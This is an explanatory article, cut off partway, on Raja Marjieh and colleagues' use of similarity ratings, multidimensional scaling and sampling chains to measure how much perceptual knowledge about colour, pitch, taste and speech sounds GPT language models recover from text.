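# Raja Marjieh's work on recovering perceptual knowledge from language models with similarity ratings and sampling chains

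## Two ways to study perception through judgments

Psychologists study perception largely through judgments. They ask people how alike two colours look, or which of two faces seems more serious, and infer the mental representation behind the answers. Raja Marjieh and his colleagues have asked large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, such questions to find out how much of human perception one can recover from language alone. Marjieh studied physics and electrical engineering at the Technion in Israel, managed a laboratory at the Max Planck Institute for Empirical Aesthetics in Frankfurt for two years, and began a doctorate in psychology at Princeton in 2021. His adviser, Thomas Griffiths, had already worked out much of the mathematics behind Marjieh's methods.

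Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, imagine an expedition to a distant planet whose inhabitants are long gone, leaving only a huge archive of text. They ask how much of the inhabitants' perceptual world the visitors could reconstruct from it. The question is hard to settle with human volunteers, since nearly anyone who can compare red with orange has seen both. A model trained only on text has never seen colours, so whatever it gets right about them must come from the text. Marjieh and colleagues treat its success as a lower bound on how much perceptual information language contains, because people experience language beyond written text and presumably learn from it in more ways than by predicting the next word.

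This project uses two methods that were designed for studying people. In the first, participants rate how similar pairs of stimuli are, and a statistical procedure turns the ratings into a map. In the second, called a sampling chain, each answer is used to make the next question, and the experimenter looks at where the sequence ends up. *What Language Reveals about Perception* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) used ratings from GPT-3 but no chains. Separate papers in 2024 used chains with its successor, GPT-4.

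### From similarity ratings to a map

A similarity rating is a number someone gives for how alike two stimuli are. RDocumentation, a reference site for the statistics language R, describes a classic set of ratings collected by the psychologist Ekman. In it, 31 people rated pairs drawn from 14 colours (91 possible pairs) on a scale from 0 for no similarity to 4 for identical. The average ratings fill a similarity matrix, a table with one row and one column for each colour.

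Researchers can measure similarity from errors instead of ratings. Groenen and Borg (2013), in *The Past, Present, and Future of Multidimensional Scaling*, describe a 1957 experiment in which 598 people who did not know Morse code heard pairs of signals and said whether the two were the same. Analysts treat two signals as more similar the more often listeners mistake them for the same one. The error rate depended on the order of the signals, and was 62% for D followed by B but only 31% for B followed by D. A distance is the same in both directions, so the analyst first makes the table of error rates symmetric.

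Multidimensional scaling (MDS) then places each stimulus as a point in a space so that similar ones lie close together. Similarly, one can redraw a county's map from the distances between every pair of its towns, though one can't tell which way is north. Distances based on judgments are never perfectly consistent, so the computer looks for the arrangement that fits them best. A common version of MDS turns each similarity into a dissimilarity δᵢⱼ and moves the points xᵢ to make the sum of (δᵢⱼ − ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖)² over all pairs as small as it can. Ordinal MDS tries to preserve only the ranking of the pairs from most to least alike.

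The axes come without labels, so the researcher has to interpret them. On the Morse map, long signals lie towards one corner and short ones towards the opposite corner, while signals with more dashes sit higher up, even though the procedure was given no information about length or dashes. It is less clear whether such a map also represents something in the listener's mind. Groenen and Borg judged in 2013 that research treating the geometry as a model of how people form judgments was over, and that most users now want a readable display of a large table. Shepard (1980), in *Multidimensional Scaling, Tree-Fitting, and Clustering*, had already pointed out that trees and clusters reveal aspects of such data that a spatial map does not.

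Roger Shepard, whose 1962 work led to ordinal MDS, also gave the field its two best-known maps. One is the colour wheel. Wavelength runs along a line from violet at the short end to red at the long end, but people find violet and red fairly alike, so a map of their similarity ratings forms a ring. The result is robust enough to appear in one person's ratings. In *Spontaneous eye movements reflect the representational geometries of conceptual spaces*, each participant rated pairs drawn from 12 colours on a scale of 1 to 9, and MDS recovered a wheel for each person.

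The other is the pitch spiral. Notes sound more alike the closer they are in frequency, but notes an octave apart, where one has double the frequency of the other, also sound alike, sometimes more so than near neighbours. For example, 220, 440 and 880 hertz are all called A. Shepard (1982), in *Geometrical approximations to the structure of musical pitch*, argued that a helix can represent both kinds of similarity and a straight scale cannot. A note's height on the helix gives its pitch, its angle gives its place within the octave, and one full turn leads from one A to the next, directly above it. He went on to propose more elaborate figures, up to a double helix in five dimensions, to capture other musical intervals.

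The pitch spiral is a less secure benchmark for human perception than the color wheel. *Do rats (Rattus norvegicus) perceive octave equivalence* describes the octave as a common basis of pitch perception across cultures, but *Geometric properties of musical scales constitute a representational primitive in melodic processing* points to recent findings of significant differences between cultures and between individuals. Marjieh lists a 2024 working paper with Griffiths and Nori Jacoby titled *Pitch is Not a Helix*.

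Ratings also become impractical for large sets of stimuli, because the number of pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of stimuli. Comparing every pair of 25 tones takes 300 comparisons, and 1,000 faces would need 499,500. The experimenter has to choose the stimuli beforehand and can learn nothing about the ones left out. In a sampling chain, the participants' answers determine which stimuli come next.

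### From Bartlett's owl to a theorem

The oldest sampling chain in psychology is serial reproduction, which Frederic Bartlett described in 1932. One person studies a picture or a story and reproduces it from memory, the next person studies that reproduction, and so on, as in the telephone game. *A rational analysis of the effects of memory biases on serial reproduction* (Xu and Griffiths, 2010) recounts two famous examples. An Egyptian hieroglyph that looked like an owl turned into a cat. English-speaking participants dropped many of the supernatural details from a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", or replaced them with familiar ones. Bartlett concluded that people distort what they remember to fit what their culture leads them to expect, and that the chain exaggerates the distortion. He could not predict how far a chain would go or where it would stop.

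In *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents*, Griffiths and Kalish (2007) analysed iterated learning, a chain in which each learner infers a language from sentences that the previous learner produced. Their learners follow Bayes' rule. Each begins with a prior, the probabilities it assigns to the possible languages before hearing any sentences. It multiplies each language's prior probability by the probability that the language would produce the sentences it heard, then rescales the results to add up to one, which gives the posterior. The learner picks a language at random according to the posterior and uses it to produce sentences for the next learner.

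Take two possible languages, one that puts the verb before the object and one that puts it after. Every learner gives the verb-first language a prior of 0.8 and the other 0.2. Each hears one sentence, which matches the speaker's language 90% of the time. A learner who hears a verb-first sentence gives the verb-first language a posterior of 0.72/(0.72 + 0.02), or 0.973. After a verb-last sentence the figure is 0.08/(0.08 + 0.18), or 0.308. If the speaker's language is verb-first, the next learner therefore adopts it with probability 0.9 × 0.973 + 0.1 × 0.308 = 0.906. If the speaker's language is verb-last, the next learner switches to verb-first with probability 0.1 × 0.973 + 0.9 × 0.308 = 0.374. Repeating the step gives these probabilities that a learner speaks the verb-first language:

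| Learners after the first speaker | First speaker verb-first | First speaker verb-last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.906 | 0.374 |
| 2 | 0.857 | 0.573 |
| 3 | 0.830 | 0.679 |
| 5 | 0.809 | 0.766 |
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.799 |

Both columns reach 0.8, the prior. After ten learners the starting language has almost no influence, and in the long run 80% of learners speak the verb-first language. This is the chain's stationary distribution, the one it settles into and keeps wherever it starts. The share stays at 80% because the share of learners leaving the verb-first language at each step, 0.8 × 0.094, equals the share joining it, 0.2 × 0.374.

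Suppose the current speaker's language h follows the prior p(h). The speaker produces data d with probability p(d|h), so the pair has probability p(h)p(d|h). The next learner sees only d and draws a new language from the posterior p(h|d). By Bayes' rule, p(d)p(h|d) equals p(h)p(d|h), so the new pair has the same distribution as the old one, and the new language also follows the prior. Statisticians call this procedure of drawing each of two unknowns in turn, given the other, Gibbs sampling.

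The proof requires learners to share a prior and to sample from the posterior. If the learners in the example always adopted the more probable language instead, they would copy whatever order they heard, and the chain would split its time evenly between the two languages even though the prior is 80 to 20. If sentences matched the language only 70% of the time, these learners would choose verb-first whatever they heard, so the chain would move there and never leave. The chain must also be able to reach every possibility from every other. If sentences matched the language 100% of the time, no learner would ever change language, and the chain would reveal only its starting point. Finally, learners must be right about how the data arise, meaning that the p(d|h) they use to interpret a sentence is the one that produced it.

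Xu and Griffiths applied the argument to memory. In their account, a person sees a stimulus through perceptual noise, infers what it really was using prior expectations, stores the inference and later reproduces it, again with noise. The inferences converge on the prior, while the reproductions, which are all the experimenter sees, converge on the prior predictive distribution, which is the prior blurred by the noise. (In the language example, 74% of sentences end up verb-first, compared with 80% of speakers.) When the prior and noise for a single quantity are both bell-shaped, each reproduction is on average λ times the last one plus (1 − λ) times the prior mean, where λ = 1/(1 + σₓ²/σ₀²), σₓ² is the variance of the noise and σ₀² is the variance of the prior. Noisier perception makes λ smaller, so the chain converges faster. In this case, the chain still centres on the prior mean if people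 store their best guess instead of a sample, though its spread changes.

Xu and Griffiths tested this with drawings of fish. Two groups of Berkeley undergraduates learned to recognise the fish of a fish farm, whose widths averaged 3.66 cm for one group and 4.72 cm for the other. Each participant then reproduced from memory the widths that the previous one had produced. After 18 participants, the averages were 3.20 and 3.68 cm. The group trained on wider fish still produced wider fish, but both averages were well below the trained means, and the gap between the groups had shrunk by more than half. Xu and Griffiths suspected that people already had an expectation about fish, so they ran chains without any training, which averaged 3.54 cm. They concluded that participants had used a compromise between that expectation and the training. This fits the result for the group trained on wide fish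 but cannot fully explain the other group's average, because 3.20 is below both 3.54 and 3.66. A chain compounds every steady error, including errors of the hand or eye that have nothing to do with expectations, and its end state does not show which errors came from expectations.

Kalish, Griffiths and Lewandowsky (2007) found more favourable evidence for the theory. They had people learn a mathematical function from examples that the previous learner had generated, and confirmed that the chains move towards the learners' own biases. *Serial reproduction reveals the geometry of visuospatial representations* (Langlois, Jacoby and colleagues, 2021) used the method in 85 online experiments with 9,202 participants, who had to remember where a dot lay on an image. After 20 rounds, the dots had gathered at the edges and corners of simple shapes, in more places than earlier methods had found.

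### Chains that start from a word

Serial reproduction shows what people expect. To study what people take a word to mean, psychologists adapted Markov chain Monte Carlo, a family of computer methods for sampling from a distribution that is too complicated to calculate directly. The computer proposes a random change to its current sample, and a formula determines whether to accept it. In Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, a participant replaces the formula by choosing which of two stimuli, such as two colours, better fits a word such as "lemon". The computer then pairs the chosen colour with a new variation of it. If people choose each colour in proportion to how well it fits, so that a colour three times as lemon-like as the other is chosen three times out of four, colours appear in the chain in proportion to their fit.

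*Gibbs Sampling with People* (Harrison et al., 2020), on which Marjieh and Peter Harrison were joint first authors, identifies two weaknesses in asking people to choose between two stimuli. Each choice yields at most one bit of information. The size of the proposed changes is also hard to set, because small steps explore slowly and large ones make it hard to pin down the best examples. The paper's alternative gives each participant a slider that changes one dimension of the stimulus while the others stay fixed. For "lavender", one person adjusts the hue until the colour looks as much like lavender as possible, the next adjusts that colour's saturation, and a third adjusts its lightness, before the cycle begins again. Because nobody has to reproduce a whole stimulus at once, as in serial reproduction, the method can handle richer material such as faces and tones of voice.

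Harrison and colleagues assume that a participant moves the slider to the position that seems best, but that random error affects each judgment of how good a position is. Their theory therefore doesn't require people to choose in proportion to fit. If the errors have a standard form, the chance of choosing a position is proportional to e^(γℓ), where ℓ is how well the stimulus fits and γ grows as the error shrinks. The chain then settles on a distribution proportional to e^(γℓ) over the whole space. When there is little error, the chain stays close to the best example and gives less information about the range of acceptable ones. In *New Behavioral Paradigms for Characterizing Representations*, Marjieh describes the idea common to these designs, which is to treat a representation as a set of subjective probabilities and build an experiment that samples from it.

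Harrison and colleagues compared the two methods on eight colour words, with 422 participants and five chains of 30 steps for each word and method. A separate group of 322 people rated how well the resulting colours matched the words. The slider chains reached higher ratings, and did so sooner. Averaging ten people's settings at every step raised the ratings further. Such ratings favour a method that finds the best example over one that maps the full range, but the slider kept its advantage when the experimenters accounted for that trade-off and for the longer time each slider trial takes.

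## Asking GPT models how alike two colours or two notes are, 2023 to 2024

Marjieh and colleagues began by having GPT-3 rate how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes were, and in February 2023 they posted the results in a preprint, *What Language Reveals about Perception*. The Cognitive Science Society printed a one-page abstract of it in its 2023 conference proceedings. In June 2023 the researchers added GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a study of colour names to the preprint and retitled it *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*. *Scientific Reports* accepted the paper in September 2024, by which time some of the figures had changed.

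### The rating task

The researchers wrote each stimulus as text. They gave colours as hex codes, the six-character codes that web pages use to specify amounts of red, green and blue (#FF0000 is pure red). They gave notes as frequencies in hertz, and tastes and instruments as words. They asked each model to rate the similarity of a pair from 0 (completely dissimilar) to 1 (completely similar). The prompt then listed three in-context examples, which were pairs already rated, to show the model what form of answer to give. One example in the timbre prompt was cello and flute, with a human rating of 0.56. The pair to be rated came last, with its rating left blank. Each model filled in the blank ten times, and the researchers averaged the answers.

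They used the same three examples for every pair in a dataset, so that the models saw only a few of the human ratings. Three pairs are 1% of the 300 possible pairs of notes, but more than a tenth of the 28 pairs in the loudness set.

Four of the six human datasets came from earlier research. The colour set was Ekman's, which covered 14 colours. The timbre set pooled 1,217 people's judgments of 12 instruments from five publications. Like the Morse data, the sets for loudness (eight tones between 71.1 and 74.6 decibels) and taste (ten flavours, including sugar, quinine and a mixture of the two) recorded mistakes instead of ratings. Marjieh and colleagues converted these mistakes into similarities with the formula sₓᵧ = √(pₓᵧpᵧₓ / pₓₓpᵧᵧ), where pₓᵧ is the probability that someone takes x for y. If people take salt for a salt substitute 30% of the time, make the opposite mistake 20% of the time,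 and identify each correctly 60% of the time, the similarity is √(0.06/0.36), or 0.41.

The researchers collected the other two datasets online. In one, 55 people in the United States rated pairs of 25 notes spanning two octaves in semitone steps. In the other, 64 people rated pairs of recorded consonants. The researchers compared a model with people by correlating the two sets of ratings across all pairs, where 1 means a perfect linear match and 0 means no linear match.

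| Domain | GPT-3, February 2023 | Best model, 2024 | Human reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pitch | 0.70 | 0.92 (GPT-4) | 0.95 |
| Loudness | 0.78 | 0.89 (GPT-3.5) | not available |
| Colour | 0.75 | 0.84 (GPT-4) | not available |
| Consonants | 0.34 | 0.57 (GPT-4) | 0.63 |
| Taste | 0.22 | 0.54 (GPT-3.5) | not available |
| Timbre | 0.42 | 0.42 (GPT-3.5) | not available |

The reliability figures measure how well people agree with one another. The researchers split the participants into two halves at random and correlated the halves' average ratings. They then applied a standard correction, 2r/(1 + r), to estimate the agreement between two full-sized groups. The June 2023 revision gave 0.90 for pitch and 0.46 for consonants, which this correction turns into the final article's 0.95 and 0.63. GPT-4's 0.57 for consonants was therefore above the human benchmark in 2023 and slightly below it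 in 2024, though still within the margin of error.

The article describes GPT-4 as "on par with human performance" in these two domains, meaning its ratings predict the group's average about as well as a second group of people would. A better model could predict that average more accurately. If the noise in the human ratings is random, a perfect model would correlate with them at the square root of the reliability, which for consonants is 0.79.

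### An octave peak and a misplaced n

The correlations could be high merely because the models rate nearby frequencies as similar. To check for finer structure, the researchers averaged the ratings of all pairs of notes the same distance apart. Similarity fell as the distance grew, then jumped at 12 semitones (an octave), as it does for Western listeners. Multidimensional scaling of GPT-3's ratings produced Shepard's helix. However, the helix adds little evidence beyond the peak at the octave, because the researchers replaced each rating with the average for its interval before drawing the map, and ratings smoothed this way tend to produce a helix whenever they have such a peak.

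GPT-4's colour ratings produced the familiar colour wheel. For this map, the researchers added colours between Ekman's to make a set of 23.

The models' judgements of consonants differed systematically from people's. People hear m and n as similar because a speaker hums both through the nose, but GPT-3 separated them. Its map grouped consonants by where in the mouth a speaker forms them, which puts m with the other lip sounds, b and p, and n with d and t, which speakers make with the tongue behind the teeth. Marjieh and colleagues describe this as a representation based on production, whereas listeners go by sound. GPT-3 made cruder mistakes in other domains, apparently because it relied on the words. It placed the English horn near the French horn, though they sound quite different and belong to different families, and it failed to place artificial sweetener near sugar.

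MDS also leaves out any pattern in the judgments that distances on a map cannot represent. Amos Tversky argued in 1977 that human similarity judgments break the rules that distances obey. For example, they can depend on the order of the pair, as the Morse errors can. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku et al., 2025), which Marjieh co-wrote, discusses Tversky's argument. The 2023 preprint left such asymmetries for later work.

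### Memorised answers, colour codes and pictures

A model could have memorised Ekman's colour ratings, which were published in 1954. Memorisation can't explain the results for pitch and consonants, because the human data were new. But each frequency in the pitch prompts matched a note of the scale exactly, so a model could have used a table that converts frequencies into notes. The researchers therefore shifted the frequencies at random by 0.1 semitones, which turns 440 hertz into about 442.5 or 437.5. GPT-4's correlation rose slightly, to 0.95, so it can't have relied only on a table of exact values, though it could have rounded each frequency to the nearest note.

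Even with new ratings, GPT-4 could have relied on established theories of perception. Textbooks explain that notes an octave apart sound alike, and they classify consonants by where and how speakers form them. When the researchers asked GPT-4 to explain its ratings, it used the word "articulation" in 78% of its explanations for consonants, and it correctly mentioned the octave in 10 of the 13 comparisons where one frequency was double the other. The result still gives a lower bound on the perceptual knowledge in text, because textbooks are text. But recovering that knowledge is much easier when the text includes research on perception.

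GPT-4 could also compare hex codes by calculating the distance between them, without knowing anything about how colours look. To test this, the researchers replaced the codes with colour names, and the correlation with human ratings fell from 0.84 to 0.79. The names came from a website that converts codes into names such as "guppie green" and "vivid gamboge", so GPT-4 may have learned some of them alongside their codes, although it could not have converted every name back exactly because two of the 14 colours were both called "red". Words that a colour brings to mind are harder to convert back into a code. The researchers collected lists of such words from 17 people in Britain, and GPT-4's similarity ratings of the lists correlated with the human colour ratings at 0.53. GPT-4 therefore doesn't need arithmetic on codes to reach a substantial correlation, though arithmetic may explain part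 of the higher correlations for codes and names.

Kawakita and colleagues (2023) tested the same concern more strictly in *Gromov-Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, using 93 colours and ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. GPT-4's ratings correlated with theirs at 0.77, but distances in LAB, a standard set of colour coordinates, reached 0.71, so a high correlation is weak evidence on its own. They then removed the colour labels and had a computer match colours between two tables of similarities, using only the pattern in each. It correctly matched 91.4% of the colours between people and GPT-4, but only 4.3% between people and LAB, where chance is about 1%. GPT-4 was therefore probably not just calculating LAB distances, which should have produced a similarly poor match.

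GPT-3.5, however, matched only 11.8%. OpenAI trained GPT-4, which gave the best match, on images as well as text, so it may have learned about colour from pictures. Marjieh and colleagues argue that pictures contributed little. GPT-4 beat the average of the other models by 0.15 for colour, but also by 0.16 for pitch and taste, where pictures should not help. When they showed GPT-4 pairs of coloured squares instead of colour codes, the correlation fell to 0.77, but in that test they gave it no in-context examples and took only one rating per pair.

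Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) reached a different conclusion in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared people's and models' ratings of about 4,442 words on 18 dimensions, such as how pleasant a thing is or how much people experience it through smell. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 more for dimensions more closely related to vision, and this relationship explained 70% of the differences in improvement. For Google's Gemini, which also learned from images, and its text-only predecessor PaLM, the figure was 26%. Neither study can isolate the effect of images, because GPT-4 differs from GPT-3.5 in other ways that OpenAI has not fully disclosed. The safest evidence about text alone is still GPT-3's score of 0.75 for colour.

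### Naming colours in English and Russian

Russian has separate everyday words for dark blue (*siniy*) and light blue (*goluboy*). The researchers tested whether the language of the prompt affects a model's answers by having 103 English speakers, 51 Russian speakers and the GPT models name 330 colours, choosing from 15 names in English or Russian. They scored agreement by whether colours that people gave the same name also shared a name in the model's answers, on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means identical groupings.

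GPT-4 scored 0.59 in English and 0.54 in Russian, ahead of GPT-3 at 0.39 and 0.35. Two groups of English speakers, one online and one in a laboratory, agreed with each other at 0.73 to 0.75. In Russian, GPT-4 separated the two blues but drew the boundary in a different place than people did. Its most frequent name was *siniy* for 18 colours and *goluboy* for 33, compared with 29 and 26 for people. It also overused turquoise, which was its most frequent name for 46 colours, compared with 15 for people.

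The June 2023 revision took the difference between languages as support for the idea that language can reshape perception. The 2024 article is more cautious and adds that the two languages may just have different names for the same perception. GPT-4's naming also got worse when the researchers gave the colours in standard coordinates other than hex codes, though its similarity ratings did not. They suspect it had learned the names largely from web pages, where hex codes are common.

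### Do the ratings show knowledge?

In the February 2023 preprint, Marjieh and colleagues warned against calling the information they had extracted "knowledge", because the model might only have learned to give answers that sound sensible. They suggested asking about the same stimuli in other ways, such as how easily people can tell them apart, and checking whether the answers imply the same structure.

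Some early evidence suggested that language models were not consistent across tasks. Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2023) studied concepts of tools, reptiles and amphibians in *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models*. They argued that people draw on a common core of meaning in different tasks, while a language model's representation of a word depends on the text around it.

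Marjieh's later work on numbers gives a clearer test, because questions about numbers have right answers. In *What is a Number, That a Large Language Model May Know It?*, Marjieh, Veselovsky and colleagues (2025) had six models rate the similarity of every pair of whole numbers from 0 to 999. They compared the ratings with two distances. Numerical distance, for positive numbers, is essentially 1 minus the ratio of the smaller number to the larger. Edit distance is the number of characters that must be changed, added or deleted to turn one string of digits into the other, so 100 and 200 are one step apart. On average, numerical distance alone explained 61% of the variation in the ratings, edit distance alone 21%, and the two together 73%. The ratings therefore reflected numbers partly as quantities and partly as strings. Hex codes and frequencies are also strings of digits, so the ratings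 of colours and notes may show some of the same mixture.

They then asked the models to choose the test tube with the concentration closest to a target. The target might be 785 parts per million, with tubes of 685 and 791 available. The second is much closer, but the first shares more digits with the target. With three-digit numbers, GPT-4o chose wrongly in 0.02% of cases, Llama-3.1-70b in 11.38% and the smaller Llama-3.1-8b in 36.86%. The similarity ratings would not have predicted this order, since numerical distance explained 78% of the variation in Llama-3.1-70b's ratings but only 43% in GPT-4o's. Evidently a model can have information that its similarity ratings do not show, and even when they do show it, the model may not use it in other tasks.

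The models' explanations don't provide much of a check either. Hauptman, Keil and colleagues (2025), in *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories*, asked people born blind, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects have. Asked about an instruction manual, GPT-4 justified its answer with "Most I've seen usually have a base color", though it was working only from text. It had learned how people explain such judgments, so its explanations about octaves and hues are weaker support for the maps than they first appear. Its estimates were still informative, correlating at 0.50 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. For comparison, blind individuals' estimates correlated at 0.59 with those of a sighted reference group, and sighted individuals' estimates correlated at 0.72 with those of the same group.

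Correlations also do not change if every rating is too low by the same amount, so they cannot detect that error. In *Language captures rich information about perceptibility*, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged whether someone could see or hear an object from a given distance. Their answers correlated highly with those of blind and sighted adults, but both models underestimated what people can perceive.

How closely a model matches people also depends on which part of experience is being rated. Xu and colleagues checked whether a model's ratings resembled an individual's as closely as another person's did. They found no evidence of a shortfall in 16 of 28 comparisons on dimensions such as pleasantness and size, but in only 4 of 24 on the senses and 2 of 20 on bodily movement. All six of these sensory and movement comparisons involved GPT-4. The researchers suggest that people rarely describe movement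 in words, which would leave a model with little to learn from. Marjieh's six domains do not include movement or touch, so the high correlations for pitch and colour are little evidence of how much a model can learn about movement or touch from text.

Singh and Chopra (2026), in *Geometry of Human Perceptual Domains Emerges Transiently in LLM Representations*, looked for structure like the colour wheel inside four small open models. They gave each model a short phrase containing a hex code, a frequency or the name of a taste, without asking for a comparison, and measured how similar its internal activity was for different stimuli. Colours formed a ring that was clearest in the early to middle layers and faded towards the output. Notes formed a smooth arc, though the maps had only two dimensions and could not have shown a full helix. So at least some of the structure is there before anyone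 asks for a rating, which one might not expect if the ratings were only plausible-sounding answers. Singh and Chopra caution that an arrangement similar to the human one is not evidence of human-like perception, and they do not show that the models use it when they rate similarity.

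## GPT-4 as a participant in sampling chains, 2024

Researchers had combined sampling chains with AI systems before anyone put GPT-4 in one. Yamakoshi, Griffiths and Hawkins (2022), in *Probing BERT's priors with serial reproduction chains*, used BERT, a Google language model from 2018 that fills in missing words. At each step they hid a randomly chosen word of a sentence and let BERT replace it, so that "food was running short" could become "time was running short" and then "time was running out". Words in the resulting sentences had much the same frequency ranking as in BERT's training text (a correlation of 0.75). However, some of the sentences were strange, such as "She grew up with three sisters and ten sisters", and people rated short ones about 10 points less natural than Wikipedia sentences on a 100-point scale.

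*Analyzing Diffusion as Serial Reproduction* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) applies the theory to diffusion models, the type of image generator behind DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion. These models learn to remove noise from pictures. The paper describes how they generate an image as a chain that repeatedly adds some noise and removes it, much as people in serial reproduction see a stimulus imperfectly and then reconstruct it. Serial reproduction ends at the same prior whatever kind of noise affects the participants, which helps explain why diffusion models work with many kinds of noise. The analysis also shows that the noise level has to change gradually so that the model only has to remove a little noise at a time, instead of turning pure noise into a picture in one step.

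In 2024, three studies used GPT-4 as the participant. Marjieh co-wrote all but the first, a study of colour whose human data came from the 2020 experiments he co-led.

### Six coloured objects

*Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (Zhu, Yan and Griffiths, 2024) compares four ways of asking GPT-4 which colours it associates with chocolate, lemon, strawberry, grass, eggshell and lavender. They wrote each colour as three numbers, for hue (0 to 360), saturation and lightness (both 0 to 100), so GPT-4 never saw a colour.

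In direct prompting, the researchers asked GPT-4 for the three numbers specifying the colour that best matches a strawberry. In yes-or-no sampling, they asked it whether randomly picked colours matched and kept those it accepted. The other two methods were chains. The two-option chain worked like Markov chain Monte Carlo with people, but GPT-4, instead of a person, chose between the current colour and a new one. Nine times out of ten, the new colour was a small variation on the current one. Otherwise it came from anywhere in the colour space, which helped the chain escape from a poor region.

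In the Gibbs chain, GPT-4 filled in a missing number where human participants had moved a slider. One prompt for strawberry gave the colour as 270, 50 and "unknown", which means a violet hue, 50% saturation and a missing lightness, and asked for a whole number to fill the gap. No lightness makes violet look like a strawberry, but suppose GPT-4 answers 45. The next prompt keeps 50 and 45 and hides the hue, so GPT-4 can now replace violet with, say, 350, a pinkish red. The prompt after that hides the saturation, and the chain continues to cycle through the three numbers.

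Zhu and colleagues collected 500 answers per run and ran each method except direct prompting four times. They set GPT-4's temperature, which controls how random its answers are, to 1 so that it sampled answers with the probabilities it had learned. The Gibbs chains typically settled within 10 steps, but the two-option chains took much longer.

To compare GPT-4 with people, the researchers divided the colour space into 1,800 cells (18 divisions of hue, 10 of saturation and 10 of lightness) and estimated how much of each distribution fell in each cell. They calculated the Hellinger distance between the distributions, which is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

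| Object | Direct prompting | Yes-or-no sampling | Two-option chain | Gibbs chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chocolate | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Lemon | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Strawberry | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Grass | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Eggshell | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Lavender | 1.00 | 0.87 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| Average | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

Two-option chains came closest to people for four of the six objects. Zhu and colleagues conclude that both kinds of chain significantly outperform the two simpler methods, but their figures support this only for two-option chains. Gibbs chains were barely better than yes-or-no sampling on average. They were worse on a second measure, the distance between GPT-4's most typical colour and people's, which averaged 6.6 for Gibbs chains and 5.0 for yes-or-no sampling. GPT-4 did better with two-option chains than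 with Gibbs chains, whereas Harrison and colleagues found that people produced better colours with sliders, the Gibbs method, than by choosing between two options.

Even the two-option chains look far from human, with distances from 0.81 to 0.98. It is not entirely clear whether the table lists distances or their squares, because the formula in the paper gives the square of the Hellinger distance. The overlap with people, where 1 would be a perfect match, is 0.19 for lavender and 0.02 for grass if the table lists squares, or 0.34 and 0.04 if it lists distances.

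The fine grid accounts for some of the gap. Each chain supplied 500 colours, while the human data contain only 150 for each object, and the grid has 1,800 cells. If people and GPT-4 both spread their colours evenly over the same 100 cells, independent samples of these sizes would still differ by about 0.17 on the printed formula by chance alone, and over 300 cells by about 0.46. The real effect is larger, since neighbouring colours in a chain resemble each other and so carry less information than independent ones. But even if the colours were spread evenly over the whole space, chance would produce only about 0.86, and the colours of an object such as a lemon cover much less of the space than that. A shortage of samples therefore probably can't explain distances of 0.95 and above.

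Two other features of the comparison push the numbers up. First, the measure treats colors in neighboring cells as no more alike than colors in distant ones. Yellows with a lightness of 49 and 51 fall into different cells, so the measure counts them as being as different as yellow and blue. Second, the human data are unusually narrow. At each step of those chains, the experimenters averaged several people's settings (ten according to Harrison and colleagues, five according to Zhu and colleagues), which removes much of the variation between people. GPT-4's single answers would look too spread out beside these averages even if they varied exactly as one person's do.

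Zhu and colleagues report no comparison between two halves of the human data, which would have shown what distance to expect between groups of people who agree on the colour of a lemon. They also give no unit for the distance between the most typical colours, so a distance of 5 could mean five points on the hue scale, which is hard to notice, or five grid cells, which could separate yellow from bluish green. The study is therefore better evidence about which way of questioning GPT-4 works best than about how closely its colours match people's.

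Cherep, Maes and Singh (2026) later repeated the task with a model that could see the colours, in *Probing Perceptual Priors of MLLMs via Gibbs Sampling with Interpretable Generative Controls*. They wanted to study how models judge images and first considered giving them sliders, but the models tended to move a slider back and forth in tiny steps. They instead combined the two kinds of chain, changing one dimension at a time, as in a Gibbs chain, and having the model choose between the old image and the new one. To check the method, they showed coloured tiles to Qwen3-VL 235B, a Chinese open-weight model, and used all eight words from the 2020 experiments. The chains centred on the expected colour every time, including light purple for lavender and dark reddish brown for chocolate. The researchers did not report how far the distributions were from the human ones, so this shows only that the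 typical colours were right.

### Grid patterns with and without words

In *Comparing Abstraction in Humans and Large Language Models Using Multimodal Serial Reproduction*, Kumar, Marjieh and colleagues (2024) used chains to test whether people and GPT-4 bring the same expectations to pictures as to words. The stimuli were 7-by-7 grids of red and white tiles. In the image-only chains, a person studied a grid for five seconds and reproduced it from memory for the next person. In the mixed chains, one person described a grid in words, the next drew a grid from the description, and a third described the new grid. The researchers recruited 348 people and ran 100 chains of 10 grids in each condition, starting both conditions from the same random grids. They then ran the same number of chains with a version of GPT-4 that accepts images.

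The design is based on an extension of the theory of serial reproduction. A person who sees a grid infers a pattern behind it, using a prior over patterns. A person who reads a description does the same, but might use a different prior, because some patterns are easy to see and hard to put into words. If the two priors are the same, adding verbal descriptions to the chain does not change its stationary distribution. If the mixed chains settle on different grids than the image-only ones, the priors must differ, provided that participants are Bayesian as the theory assumes.

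Kumar and colleagues measured the complexity of the grids in three ways. The first estimates the length of the shortest computer program that prints the grid. The second is entropy, which depends only on how many tiles are each colour. It is almost 1 bit if about half the tiles are red and 0.59 if 7 of the 49 are. The third measures how hard it is to predict a tile from its neighbours.

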